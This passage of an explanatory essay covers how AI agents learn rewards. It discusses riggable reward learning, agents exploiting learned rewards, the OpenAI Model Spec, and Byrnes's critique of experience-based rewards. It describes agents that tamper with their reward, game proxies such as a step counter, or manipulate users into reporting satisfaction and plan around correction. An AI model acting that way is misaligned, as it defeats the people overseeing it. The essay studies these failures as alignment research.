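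Skalse and Abate also identify a case where the problem disappears. If the tenant makes noisy choices of a known kind, and the agent uses the inferred reward only in the environment where it learned it, that reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. The agent then doesn't need to know which of the two reasons makes red worth 0.9.

Observations from several environments can also reduce the ambiguity. If the tenant keeps pressing red after the heater improves, the agent can rule out the strange reward. The agent could also rule out that reward in advance if the designer said that only the room's temperature matters, because the strange reward depends on which switch the tenant pressed. The designer must therefore know something about the environments the agent will face, or about what may matter in them. It is often easier to specify what may matter, but the designer can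 get this wrong. In the gas leak example, a designer who said that only temperature matters would have stopped the agent from ever learning that gas matters too.

### Choosing whom to ask

An agent that learns its reward while acting may also influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Either parent gives a definite answer when asked, and that answer becomes the child's reward. Becoming a banker is easier, so it earns 10 under the banker reward, while becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor reward.

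Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who wants the highest total will ask the mother. Even if asking her takes 1 off the total, the child gets 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. The child already knew both answers, so asking taught the child nothing and was only a way to choose the easier goal.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change which reward it should expect to end up with. Being *uninfluenceable* is stricter than not being riggable. It means that facts about the environment already determine the reward, or the chances of each possible reward, and the agent can only discover those facts. For example, if both parents always agree, asking either one only reveals what was already true.

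A process can be unriggable and still go wrong. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to learn from the coin that its own side should win. Before the toss, it can press a button that swaps the two rewards, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will press the button, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

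The researchers tested the career example on a small grid. The agent could collect money as a banker or a stethoscope as a doctor, and each ordinary step carried a penalty of 0.1. The father was one square away and the mother two. In the table, the correct reward is the one the mother would name. The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first and is undecided if it asks neither. The *counterfactual* agent uses the answer it would have got by going straight to the mother, whatever it actually does.

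| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Its true total | Counterfactual agent's true total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the agent knows this | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", and the agent knows this | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father because he is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
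| The parents agree, but the agent doesn't know on what | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent wastes time asking a question whose answer it already knows, because the banker reward becomes official only if it asks. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would be inconvenient.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward is in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write its own reward and put it in. If the instruction instead refers to the reward that would have been there if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent learns nothing useful by tampering with the envelope.

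This fix requires a lot of prior knowledge. The agent must predict what would have happened without it, and the designer must define terms such as "ask" and "parent" so that they still apply if the agent's picture of the world changes. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and that avoiding this "requires that much be sorted out rigorously in advance." Leaving the reward open to later correction lets designers learn from exploration, but it also lets the agent influence the correction.

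### Feedback that keeps up with the agent

The most common way to learn a reward is *reward modelling*, in which people judge examples of an agent's behaviour and a neural network learns to predict their judgments. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates learning what to achieve, which relies on the user's feedback, from learning how to achieve it, which relies on reinforcement learning. The user doesn't have to write a reward function, but the model must be right about behaviour that nobody has judged, and a low average error doesn't guarantee this.

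In DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, people taught simulated agents tasks such as doing a backflip and driving alongside another car. If people stopped giving feedback early in training, the agents tended to exploit the learned reward, because they kept exploring and reached situations that nobody had judged. People therefore have to keep giving feedback for as long as the agent keeps reaching new situations. This resembles writing a reward in drafts, with people's judgments replacing the designer's revisions.

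### Principles and judgment

Developers of language models also describe the behaviour they want in ordinary words, as OpenAI does in its public Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, its October 2026 announcement of a new version, OpenAI says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The new version rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

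According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI removed much of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec and added a section on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. A "chain of command" determines which instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

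This approach resembles inverse reward design in that the model should treat an instruction as evidence of what someone wants and interpret it in context. The main difference is that Rob had to infer from a reward and a map that Alice might dislike lava, whereas a language model has already learned from human writing that lava burns, that gas explodes and that people don't want their vases broken. This knowledge can fill in much of what a short principle leaves out, as customs and courts do for a contract, so the principle can replace a very long list.

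A written principle still has to affect the model's behaviour. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of its Model Spec and is exploring training methods to help them learn its principles. If the training rewards behaviour that only appears to follow a principle, the reward can fail in the same ways as any other proxy.

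Examples can show a model how to apply a principle, but only if they cover cases where the answer is in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that several considerations support the same answer in many of the new examples. A model could get all of these right without having learned what to do when its principles conflict. The examples leave the most important question open, as a map without lava does.

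### Adjusting the reward through experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed that future agents should learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world. For example, if a user asked for help getting fit, a neural network would build a reward from their heart rate, sleep and step count. The user could then report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward to correct mistakes. This way, a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning.

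The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the agent could get a high reward by attaching the user's step counter to a paint shaker. Adding satisfaction to the reward would give a capable agent a reason to force or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction. Adjusting the reward doesn't help if every reward the network can produce is dangerous. Byrnes compares this to choosing a spot in a snake pit.

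This objection requires measurements that distinguish walking from running the paint shaker. Suppose the step counter records 10,000 steps in both cases, and all the other measurements are the same. Every reward built from these measurements then gives the two cases the same score. The user's complaints can lower the weight on steps, but no weight will make the network score walking higher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the same limit when they said that the true reward, or something close to it, must be among Rob's candidates.

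The objection is weaker if the network can use richer observations, such as video of the user's day. Byrnes gives examples of how particular rewards would go wrong but does not prove that every reward in such a large family must be dangerous. He also thinks a good reward function probably exists. Silver and Sutton sketch a method but don't show that their family of rewards contains a safe one.

They also disagree about whether corrections will come in time. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver discusses the well-known example of a system that covers the world in paperclips. Silver suggests that a system guided by human well-being would change course once the paperclips began to distress people, but adds that much research is still needed. Byrnes accepts that training an agent, seeing what goes wrong and changing the reward works well today, but expects this to fail once an agent can foresee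 the correction and plan around it.

Silver's remedy suits harms that grow slowly and that people can see and report. It doesn't suit cases where the first sign of distress comes too late, as in a gas explosion, or where the agent controls what people see. In these cases, someone has to know enough before the agent acts to keep it away from the switch or prevent it from tampering with the feedback.
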